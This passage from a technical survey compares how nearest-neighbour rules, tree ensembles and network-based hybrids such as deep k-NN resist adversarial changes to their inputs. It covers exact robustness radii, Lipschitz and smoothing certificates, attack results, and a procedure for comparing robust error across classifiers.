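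Letting the switches in the integer programme take any value between 0 and 1 worked badly. On particle-collision data, this gave a robustness certificate of only 0.00035 and still took 50 minutes per input.

### The size of ensembles that verifiers can handle

Exact solvers have become much more practical for tabular data with a few dozen features. Much of this work concerns counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as a refused loan. With two labels, finding that change is the same problem as finding the closest adversarial example.

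*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that cannot be part of a solution. The program chooses an interval between neighbouring thresholds for each feature, since the exact value within an interval doesn't affect the prediction. The experiments used ensembles of 100 trees with depth 5 on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features. Constraint programming and an existing integer programming method each found the smallest l1 change, and proved it was the smallest, for more than 99% of inputs within 15 minutes. For random forests that add up the trees' confidence scores, median times per dataset ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds with constraint programming and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds with integer programming.

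The hardened MNIST ensemble from 2015 may still be hard to verify despite these results, because it had 1,000 deeper trees and 784 features. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted ensembles took about a tenth as long to verify as random forests, although differences in the depth and number of trees may explain part of this.

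Other verifiers search the whole input space instead of the area around one input. They look for any pair of inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as age or sex, but get very different outputs. According to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), one such method can handle ensembles of 800 trees.

Counting all the regions where this happens is harder than finding one pair. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate counter and tests it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. The counter solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, and fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

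## Nearest neighbours on the features of a network

Nearest-neighbour rules that compare raw pixels are usually inaccurate on photographs, because two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel. A common remedy is to first pass each image through a neural network, called an encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The nearest-neighbour rule then compares the input's features with the stored features of the training images. The exact method still works for this rule, but it measures changes to the features instead of changes to the image.

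### Two radii for one classifier

Let φ(x) be the feature vector of x. The feature radius is the distance from φ(x) to the closest feature vector with a different label. The input radius is the size of the smallest change to x that alters the prediction.

For 1-NN with Euclidean distance, the quadratic programmes described earlier give the feature radius once feature vectors replace the input and the training points. An attacker who changes the image, however, has to find an x′ that satisfies

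2(φ(x_j) − φ(x_i)) · φ(x′) ≥ ‖φ(x_j)‖² − ‖φ(x_i)‖²

for some other-class point x_j and every same-class point x_i. This is linear in φ(x′), but φ(x′) is not a linear function of x′. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, give this as the reason why the exact method fails behind a network. The attacker has to work backwards through the encoder to find an image whose features fall in the right region.

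A ReLU encoder is linear within each activation region, so solving one quadratic programme for each pair of region and other-class point would give the exact input radius. With N hidden units, there could be 2^N programmes for each other-class point.

The earlier network that computes the size of a cut shows that no method can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP. Suppose that network is the encoder and its output g is the only feature. One stored point is the centre of the box, with feature 0 and label A, and the other has feature 2 and label B. Such a second point exists if some vertex has d edges, with d at least 2, because setting that vertex's input to 2/d and all the others to 0 gives feature 2. If ties go to A, the 1-NN rule returns B exactly when g is greater than 1. The feature radius at the centre is therefore 1 for every graph, but the l-infinity input radius still depends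 on the size of the largest cut and is NP-hard to compute.

A claim that the robustness of such a classifier is known exactly normally refers to feature space. It holds for an attacker who can set the feature vector directly, for example by sending features to a service that expects users' devices to compute them. It doesn't give the radius for an attacker who sends an image.

The closest feature vector with a different label may also be one that no image can produce. Suppose an encoder ends in a ReLU layer and maps the input and two stored images to the same coordinates as the input, P and R in the earlier worked example. The closest point on the bisector is (0.6, −0.3), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Requiring non-negative features keeps the programme convex, as the limits on pixel values did, but there may still be no image that the encoder maps to the point the programme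 finds.

### From a feature radius to an input certificate

A successful attack on the image has to move its features at least as far as the feature radius. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a change of size r to the image moves the features by at most Lr. Therefore

input radius ≥ feature radius / L

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves this for any choice of distances in the two spaces. Replacing the exact feature radius with a certificate in feature space gives a smaller but still valid bound.

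For the encoder built from the earlier triangle graph, the Lipschitz constant under l-infinity changes is 4, so the bound is ¼, which equals the exact input radius. But for any graph, this constant is twice the size of the largest cut, so it is as hard to compute as the radius. Software usually multiplies the largest stretch of each layer instead. In this network, a change of size r can alter a hidden unit's input by 2r, and the output adds up six units, so the product is 12. The certified radius is then only 1/12, a third of the true radius.

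The product can be far too large because different layers may stretch the input in different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the opposite. The encoder then returns positive inputs unchanged, but the product of the layers' largest stretches is 100. If the feature radius is 0.683, as in the earlier example with P, Q and R, the certificate is only 0.00683.

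Reducing L doesn't necessarily improve the certificate, because it can also bring the stored points closer together. For example, halving every feature halves both L and the feature radius, so the certificate doesn't change. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) trained an MNIST encoder whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 at every layer. They then applied 1-NN to different layers and computed the triangle-inequality certificate for each image.

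| Features compared | Accuracy | Average l2 certificate | Certified for changes below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% |
| Last encoder layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% |

Deeper layers gave slightly higher accuracy but much smaller certificates. The divisor is 1 in every row, so the certificates shrink entirely because the gaps between the classes are smaller. For the first layer, an attack needed an average change of 1.82, more than twice the certificate. Some of this difference comes from using the triangle inequality to compute the certificate. The exact feature radius would give a certificate at least as large.

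Encoders trained without such a limit can stretch distances much more. In the same study, the largest factor by which the third layer of an ordinary MNIST network stretched small changes to an image averaged 26.2 over the test images. At an image with that stretch, a feature radius of 1 cannot certify a change larger than 0.038. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, reduced the average to 1.76, at which the same radius could certify a change of at most 0.57.

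Khan and colleagues instead penalise an encoder during training when random noise moves its features too far. Their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under an l-infinity attack of size 0.20, while models without the penalty almost completely failed. The method does not provide a certificate, because checking random changes cannot prove that L holds for every possible change.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

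The best-known hybrid is deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* to make networks more robust and easier to interpret. It finds the 75 training images with the most similar features at each layer and adds up their votes across the layers. It also gives each prediction a credibility score by comparing the neighbours' agreement with that on a separate set of ordinary images. The idea was that an attacked image's features would still resemble those of its true class in the early layers, so its neighbours would disagree.

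The neighbours can also help explain a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel used a well-known example in which a network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The nearest training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players, which suggests that the ball had influenced the first prediction.

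In the first robustness tests, three standard attacks reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to between 0.7% and 27.1%, while deep k-NN's accuracy on the same images was between 16.8% and 94.4%. But those attacks targeted the network's output and ignored the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack that made an image's first-layer features resemble those of one image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with changes of up to 0.1. They argued that the successful changes often altered what a person would see in the image.

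Copying the features of one particular image is harder than necessary, because the attacker only has to change the result of the neighbours' vote. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the vote with a smooth approximation so that they could use gradient-based optimisation. On MNIST, with an l-infinity limit of 0.2, the earlier attack left deep k-NN with 88.9% accuracy and the new one left it with 17.4%. At 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. For l2 changes, the new attack succeeded on every image with an average change of 2.16, while the earlier attack had an average change of 3.46 and still left 16.0% accuracy.

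Other attacks soon did better. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to imitate the neighbours' votes and attacked that network instead. Their attack reduced deep k-NN's accuracy on MNIST to about 6% with an average l2 change of 1.49. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack updates its choice of training points as the image moves and tries several starting points. It succeeded on all 100 images tested for each classifier. The table compares its average l2 changes with those of their 2019 attack.

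| Classifier | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| k-NN on one layer's features | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Deep k-NN, adversarially trained network | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| k-NN on one layer's features, adversarially trained network | 2.93 | 2.30 |

A standard attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool the ordinary network alone and 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained network alone. Deep k-NN therefore seemed to add some robustness to the ordinary network, but less than adversarial training did. This ranking is uncertain because the figures are all upper bounds from attacks, and the networks and the hybrids faced different attacks.

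When there is no encoder, the exact method can be used to measure the 2020 attack's error. On a 1-NN classifier that compared raw pixels to tell 3s from 5s, the attack needed an average change of 2.75, while Sitawarin and Wagner used the exact method to find a true average radius of 2.48, so the attack overestimated robustness by 11%. They had no exact result to check the attack against for the hybrids, where a non-convex network makes the search harder.

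The credibility score is also an imperfect defence. In the 2019 tests, rejecting every image scoring below 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.8% to 91.2%, and 28% of the adversarial images made with changes of up to 0.2 still passed. Sitawarin and Wagner were more optimistic in 2020 because their new attack needed an average l2 change of 3.39, which was clearly visible, to reach a score of at least 0.275. However, Li and colleagues had already reached an average score of 0.46 with an average change of 3.0.

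### Features of large pretrained models

Many current systems use the same design with a large pretrained encoder. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this design as a filter for pornographic images. They stored 500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 borderline images, and gave each new image the label of the stored image with the most similar features. The attacker knew the encoder but not the stored images, and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table shows the share of unsafe images that the filter labelled correctly.

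| Encoder | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DINO, trained on images without labels | 86.8% | 12.7% |
| LipSim, built to have L at most 1 | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning | 92.2% | 75.0% |

Adversarial fine-tuning made the filter much more robust without reducing its accuracy on unaltered unsafe images. The 75.0% is only an upper bound, and an attacker who knew the stored images might do better. LipSim's low score is compatible with its Lipschitz limit, which applies to l2 changes. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 is an l2 change of about 12. The limit allows such a change to move the features by up to about 12, which rules nothing out, because features scaled to length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

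The feature radius would be easy to compute for all four filters. They compare features by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, but the condition for a vector to be more similar to one stored vector than to another is still linear. For each unsafe image, this would mean solving 1,000 quadratic programmes, one for each stored image from the other two classes. But the results would not show which filter best resists changes to pixels, because each encoder stretches distances differently.

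Converting these radii is difficult because tight Lipschitz bounds are hard to find for transformers (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, *LipShiFT*, 2025), which many of these encoders use. The bound must also account for any image preprocessing. CLIP's standard preprocessing divides colour values by about 0.26, which multiplies the bound by almost four. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) calculates that the resulting bound is 1.91 times as large as it would be with division by 0.5.

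Randomized smoothing avoids the need to bound L. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average an encoder's features over many noisy copies of the image. They prove that after any l2 change of size ε, the averaged features have a cosine similarity with the original features of at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the normal distribution function. S is (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the original image.

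Xia and colleagues apply this to finding the best caption for an image, which is a 1-NN problem with one stored vector for each label. If all vectors have length 1, the distance from the image's features to the bisector of the best caption and a rival is

(a − b) / √(2(1 − t))

where a and b are the image's similarities to the two captions and t is the captions' similarity to each other. The smallest such distance over all rivals is the exact feature radius. For example, if a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and t = 0.8, the distance is 0.079. Guaranteeing that this rival cannot win then requires the features to keep a cosine similarity of more than 0.997 with the original.

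Many of Xia and colleagues' results use a much weaker requirement, that the similarity stays above 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius for CLIP was 0.101, and it rose to 0.455 when they added a module that removes noise and refines the features. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a change of 0.455 amounts to changing every colour value by about a third of the smallest step a standard image file can store.

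The strongest attack needed much larger changes. With the added module, 98.0% of images still met the requirement after attacks of size 2, and 58.2% after attacks of size 4, but the certificates covered only 0.8% of images at size 0.75. For a typical image, the smallest change that breaks the requirement could therefore be anywhere from about 0.45 to more than 4.

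## Comparing nearest neighbours and networks under attack

Such a wide gap between certificate and attack makes it hard to say whether a network is more robust than another classifier. Comparisons usually use robust error, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong with a change of at most ε. For 1-NN with Euclidean distance, robust error is known exactly, because the exact method finds the radius at every test input. For a network, it is known only to within a range. An attack gives the lower end, and certificates give the upper end if every input without a certificate counts as an error.

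An evaluation that uses only attacks can show that a network is less robust than 1-NN, but never that it is more robust. Suppose the robust error of 1-NN is 30%. If an attack raises a network's error to 40%, the network is less robust, because a better attack could only raise its error further. If the attack raises the error to only 10%, the network may still be less robust, because a better attack might raise it to 50%. Showing that the network is more robust requires certificates for more than 70% of the test inputs.

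### A procedure for comparing classifiers

A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Fix the test inputs, the perturbation norm, the permitted sizes and the range of valid pixel values in advance, and use the same ones for every classifier.
2. Report each classifier's clean error, which is its error on unaltered inputs.
3. Report a lower and an upper bound on its robust error. The lower bound counts the inputs that it misclassifies or that an attack defeats. The upper bound counts all inputs except those that it classifies correctly with a certificate. Exact analysis makes the two equal.
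4. Call one classifier more robust only if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound. If the ranges overlap, give no verdict.

Robust error is a safer basis for comparing classifiers than the average radius. A classifier that always returns the same label has an infinite radius everywhere, so it would rank first on average radius over correctly classified inputs, whereas robust error includes all its mistakes. Each classifier also gets a different set of inputs right, so the averages are taken over different inputs.

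Networks should be compared at several attack sizes because a small increase in ε can change the result greatly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained an MNIST network on attacked images from anywhere in each training image's Voronoi cell, instead of limiting the changes to a fixed size. Under attack, it did about as well as a standard adversarially trained network for l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in the standard network's training. At 0.4, the new network still classified 76.3% of images correctly, while the standard one classified only 2.6% correctly and so is not robust at this size. The new network's robustness at 0.4 remains unproven, because the 76.3% was measured with only two attacks and other attacks could lower it.

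### 1-NN against a network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared their exact results for 1-NN with bounds of the kind published for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. They allowed an l-infinity change of up to 0.1.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean error | Robust error, lower bound | Robust error, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
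| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| MNIST | Network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |

The attacks are enough to show that the network was less robust on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST the difference was small and neither classifier did well. The 1-NN rule was correct and robust on 21.75% of images, and the network on at most 18.15%.

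The network's upper bound of 100% is uninformative. The verification method certified no images, which could be because the network was fragile or because the certificates were weak. Wang and colleagues also compare the upper bounds directly, which gives 1-NN a lead of 73 percentage points on MNIST, but some of that lead could be due to weak certificates for the network.

The result applies only to a network that nobody had tried to make robust. Wang and colleagues describe the network's layers but not its training, but its figures match those that Wong and Kolter, who developed the verification method, published in 2018 for an ordinarily trained network. Wong and Kolter also trained networks to do well under their own verification method. On MNIST, this gave a clean error of 1.8% and a robust error of at most 5.8% for the same changes. On Fashion-MNIST, the clean error was 21.7% and the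 robust error at most 34.5%. Both upper bounds are far below the exact robust errors of 1-NN, so these networks were more robust. Later methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP have reduced the upper bound on MNIST to less than 2%.

For photographs, the comparison hardly needs an exact calculation, because 1-NN is inaccurate even without an attack. Applied to raw pixels, it classifies fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its accuracy under attack cannot be higher. The MTL-IBP network described earlier has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. Wang and colleagues do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they note that its clean error is poor on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

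The exact l2 results for MNIST lead to the same conclusion. Voráček and Hein's 1-NN rule was correct and robust on 52.1% of test images for changes of up to 1.5. In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson limited a network's Lipschitz constant during training and certified about 63% of the images for changes of up to 1.58. Networks without good certificates are harder to compare with 1-NN. The standard attack on Sitawarin and Wagner's adversarially trained network needed an average l2 change almost twice the average exact radius of 1-NN in Wang and colleagues' sample, so the network may well be more robust, although an attack cannot prove it.

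### Weak attacks can reverse a ranking

A weak attack can overestimate one classifier's robustness much more than another's. In Yang and colleagues' tests of 1-NN, the straight-line attack overestimated robustness most on a credit-approval dataset, where it needed an average l-infinity change of 0.442, while the exact minimum averaged 0.151.

Using the same attack on every classifier does not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, which uses only the labels a classifier returns, on 1-NN and a single decision tree. They could compute the exact radius for both, and on four of their nine datasets the attack ranked the two classifiers' robustness in the wrong order.

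| Dataset | 1-NN, attack | Tree, attack | 1-NN, exact | Tree, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.364 | 0.334 | 0.137 | 0.255 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.070 | 0.123 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and shirts | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dresses and sandals | 0.244 | 0.185 | 0.075 | 0.115 |

The tree's exact average radius was 1.5 to 2.7 times that of 1-NN across the four datasets, but the attack made 1-NN appear more robust on all of them. It overestimated the radius by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 for the tree and 2.7 to 4.8 for 1-NN. No one could have detected this from the attack's figures alone.

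Stronger attacks have also overturned claims about defences that combine nearest neighbours with networks. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 defence applied k-NN to the features of a robustly trained network. In the notes to their code, *Adversarial Examples on KNN (and its neural network friends)*, they now call the reported results inaccurate because their later attack caused misclassification with smaller l2 changes. They conclude that the defence is not significantly better than adversarial training, except perhaps in clean accuracy. The new attack does not affect the certificates from the same work, because these don't depend on the strength of an attack.

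### What happens when the norm changes

Hagai and Weiss made a much larger comparison in 2024. They compared 1-NN with networks trained by TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, on 135 two-class tasks, one for every pair of classes within CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The training used l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two datasets. They also tested l2 changes of up to 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the other two.

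The table gives average accuracy on test images, with the TRADES settings chosen separately for each task.

| Dataset | Classifier | Unaltered | l-infinity changes | l2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
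| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |

TRADES scored higher against the kind of change used in its training, and 1-NN scored higher against l2 changes. Hagai and Weiss average the scores across the two norms and conclude that 1-NN is more robust overall.

The MNIST figures for 1-NN cannot both be exact if they describe the same images. Hagai and Weiss set the l2 limit at 8.4, which is the l2 size of changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 (0.3 × √784). The l2 attacker can therefore make every change that the l-infinity attacker can, so no classifier can be robust on more images against the l2 attacker. Yet the table gives 1-NN 85.4% in l2 and 79.4% in l-infinity.

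Hagai and Weiss attacked the networks with APGD-CE, a standard gradient-based attack. They say they calculated the robust accuracy of 1-NN exactly, but the method they describe, the triangle-inequality certificate, gives only a lower bound.

Earlier measurements also conflict with the 85.4%. When Wang and colleagues tested 1-NN on 0s and 8s, a straight-line attack needed an average l2 change of 2.89. With that average, at most 2.89/8.4, or 34%, of the images could need a change of 8.4 or more. If the average over all pairs of digits were 85.4%, 0s and 8s would be an extreme exception.

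A limit of 8.4 is also too large for a sensible test on MNIST. An average digit is only about 9 away from a blank image, so the attacker can almost erase it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, attacked images of 1s with changes of size 3 and found that the true digit was already ambiguous to people.

The CIFAR-10 results don't have these problems. Hagai and Weiss checked that changes of 1.74 were hardly visible, and the accuracy of 1-NN is lower in l2 than in l-infinity, as it must be. If the 1-NN figures are right, 1-NN was more robust than the networks to l2 changes, because the attack reduced the networks' accuracy to 27.9%. The results don't settle which was more robust to l-infinity changes. The attack gives only an upper bound of 73.4% on the networks' robust accuracy, which could be below the 58.8% of 1-NN. Training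 the networks against both kinds of change raised their accuracy under l2 attack only to 28.6%.

Hagai and Weiss also tested all 69 l-infinity models for CIFAR-10 available from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. These models classify all ten classes, and the training data for one included an extra 50 million computer-generated images. The networks were much more accurate than 1-NN on test images under l-infinity attack, but 1-NN was more accurate than almost all of them under l2 changes of up to 1.74. One TRADES model kept more than 54% accuracy under the l-infinity attack but fell below 5% under the l2 changes.

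The l2 attacker gains more than Hagai and Weiss suggest when they describe the l2 changes as only slightly different from those in training. An l2 attacker can change 192 colour values by 32/255 instead of changing all 3,072 by 8/255. The limit of 1.74 is also about three and a half times RobustBench's l2 limit of 0.5. The experiment shows that robustness in one norm may not carry over to another, but not how 1-NN would compare with networks trained for l2 changes of this size.

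### Clean accuracy and the choice of attacker

Whether lower robust error is worth a higher clean error depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share p of all inputs, and each altered input is the worst possible one. A classifier's overall error is then

(1 − p) × clean error + p × robust error

With Wang and colleagues' MNIST figures, 1-NN has a lower overall error than the ordinary network when p is above about 4%. On Fashion-MNIST, where 1-NN makes many more clean errors, p has to be above 80%. These thresholds use the lower bound on the network's robust error. If its true robust error were 100%, they would fall to 3% and 39%. The range for Fashion-MNIST is wide only because the network's exact robust error is unknown.

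The result can also depend on which changes the attacker may make. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, point out that if the permitted distance ε is large, an attacker can turn one real example into another. In their example, the point (1, 1) is labelled A and the point (2, 1) is labelled B. If the attacker can move a point by 1, a classifier that is robust at the first point must wrongly label the second point A. A classifier then scores better on the usual measure if it ignores a real difference between classes.

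Kim and colleagues solve this by keeping each altered example inside its own Voronoi cell as well as within ε of its starting point. 1-NN is then perfectly robust on the training data for every ε, because it gives each cell a single label. Any other classifier with this property can differ from 1-NN only on the cell boundaries. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the measure amounts to agreement with 1-NN. It avoids the conflict between accuracy and robustness, but 1-NN would always win a comparison with a network under these rules.

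Robust accuracy on training images favours 1-NN for a similar reason. The nearest neighbour of a training image is the image itself, so its robust radius is at least half the distance to the nearest training image of another class. Hagai and Weiss found that 1-NN was robust on 100% of CIFAR-10 training images, far more than any of the networks. Test images lack this guarantee, and the robust accuracy of 1-NN on them was between 53% and 59%.

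### When a nearest-neighbour rule is robust

The robustness of a nearest-neighbour rule depends mainly on how far apart the classes are and how densely the training points cover them, so a radius can be small even when it can be computed exactly.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analyse the favourable case, in which each class lies on its own surface and the surfaces are at least 2R apart. Suppose every point on a surface has a training point of the same class within distance δ. An input that an attacker has moved by up to ε from its surface is then at most ε + δ from a training point of its own class, and at least 2R − ε from every other class. The 1-NN rule therefore gives the right label as long as

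δ < 2(R − ε)

By comparison, an idealised form of adversarial training guarantees the right label only within distance R of each training point. This requires δ to be at most R − ε, so the training points have to be twice as close together as they do for nearest neighbours.

The idealised training can need far more data than 1-NN. For example, if two parallel flat sheets are 2 apart, then R = 1. With ε = 0.5, Pythagoras's theorem shows that 1-NN is robust if every point on a sheet has a training point within 1.41, while the idealised training needs one within 0.87. If the sheets have ten dimensions, the idealised training needs roughly (1.41/0.87)¹⁰, or about 130, times as many points.

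This comparison is with a guarantee, and real networks often give the right label well beyond what it covers. The number of points 1-NN needs also grows exponentially with the dimension of the surfaces, which may help explain why 1-NN does badly on photographs.

If the classes overlap, more data can make 1-NN less robust. Suppose 90% of the examples around some input are labelled A and 10% are labelled B, at random. As the training set grows, B points appear closer and closer to the input, and a single one is enough to change a 1-NN prediction nearby. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the robustness radius shrinks towards zero for every fixed k. With k = 5, a given group of five neighbours has a B majority less than 1% of the time, but with enough data such a group will exist arbitrarily close to the input.

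Accuracy on unaltered inputs would give little sign of this problem. In this example, the best possible rule always answers A and is wrong 10% of the time. The error of 1-NN approaches 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, even as its radius approaches zero.

Voting over more neighbours averages out the random labels. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), for n training points in d dimensions, k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always returns the most likely label. They consider such values of k too high for practical use. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, √(dn log n) is about 23,000, nearly four times the number of images of each digit. The Bayes-optimal classifier may itself not be robust, because the most likely label can change in a region that contains many inputs.

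### Removing training points

Removing some training points can make 1-NN more robust and still allow exact analysis. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri keep the training points whose labels clearly match those of nearby points, then remove as few of the others as possible so that no two points with different labels are close together. Yang and colleagues simplify this to adversarial pruning, which removes as few points as possible so that any two points with different labels are more than 2r apart, for a chosen r.

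For example, suppose a line has training points labelled A at 0 and 1 and points labelled B at 1.2 and 2.2. With r = 0.3, the points at 1 and 1.2 are too close, so pruning must remove one. Removing the one at 1.2 moves the boundary between the labels from 1.1 to 1.6. The radius of an input at 0.9 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, but the prediction for an input at 1.3 changes from B to A, which is an error if its true label is B.

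Finding the fewest points to remove is a vertex cover problem, in which an edge joins each pair of differently labelled points that are too close. The problem can be solved in polynomial time with two labels but is NP-hard with three or more. In the harder case, a greedy method separates the classes by removing at most twice as many points as necessary.

Yang and colleagues also describe the ideal classifier that pruning approximates. It uses the true distribution of the data to assign each label a region, keeping the regions at least 2r apart and capturing as many correctly labelled examples as possible. They prove that this classifier has the lowest possible robust error for changes smaller than r. When r is zero, it is the Bayes-optimal classifier.

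With r = 0.3, pruning increased the average l-infinity radius of 1-NN on all nine datasets, by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7. The radii before and after pruning are both exact. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Training points kept | Average radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 93% | 0.151 → 0.249 | 80.5% → 82.0% |
| Forest cover | 71% | 0.066 → 0.289 | 72.5% → 68.5% |
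| Diabetes | 67% | 0.035 → 0.164 | 69.5% → 66.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and shirts | 61% | 0.029 → 0.075 | 80.0% → 76.5% |
| Artificial four-cluster data | 68% | 0.090 → 0.278 | 100% → 75.0% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 86% | 0.070 → 0.097 | 97.5% → 96.5% |

Pruning did at least as well as Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's method on all nine datasets and better on five. Adversarial training, which here meant adding attacked copies of the training points with their original labels, reduced the radius on eight of them. The copies probably did harm because they lay just across the old boundary, close to points with the other label.

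The average radius stayed below 0.3 on every dataset, even though pruning had left gaps of more than 0.6 between training points with different labels. Some test inputs lie inside these gaps. Yang and colleagues also measured the gaps in l-infinity, while the 1-NN rule used Euclidean distance.

They also report improvements by factors of up to 3.3 for 3-NN and 3.6 for random forests. These factors are less certain because each is a ratio of two results from an approximate attack. If pruning made the attack less effective, the ratio would rise even with no change in the true radius.

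Even an exact radius can mislead if clean accuracy is left out. The largest improvement was on the diabetes data, where the pruned 1-NN rule's average radius grew 4.7 times but its accuracy fell to 66.0%. After heavier pruning with r = 0.5, a 3-NN rule also scored 66.0% while giving every diabetes test input the same label. The pruned 1-NN rule was therefore no more accurate than always predicting that label.
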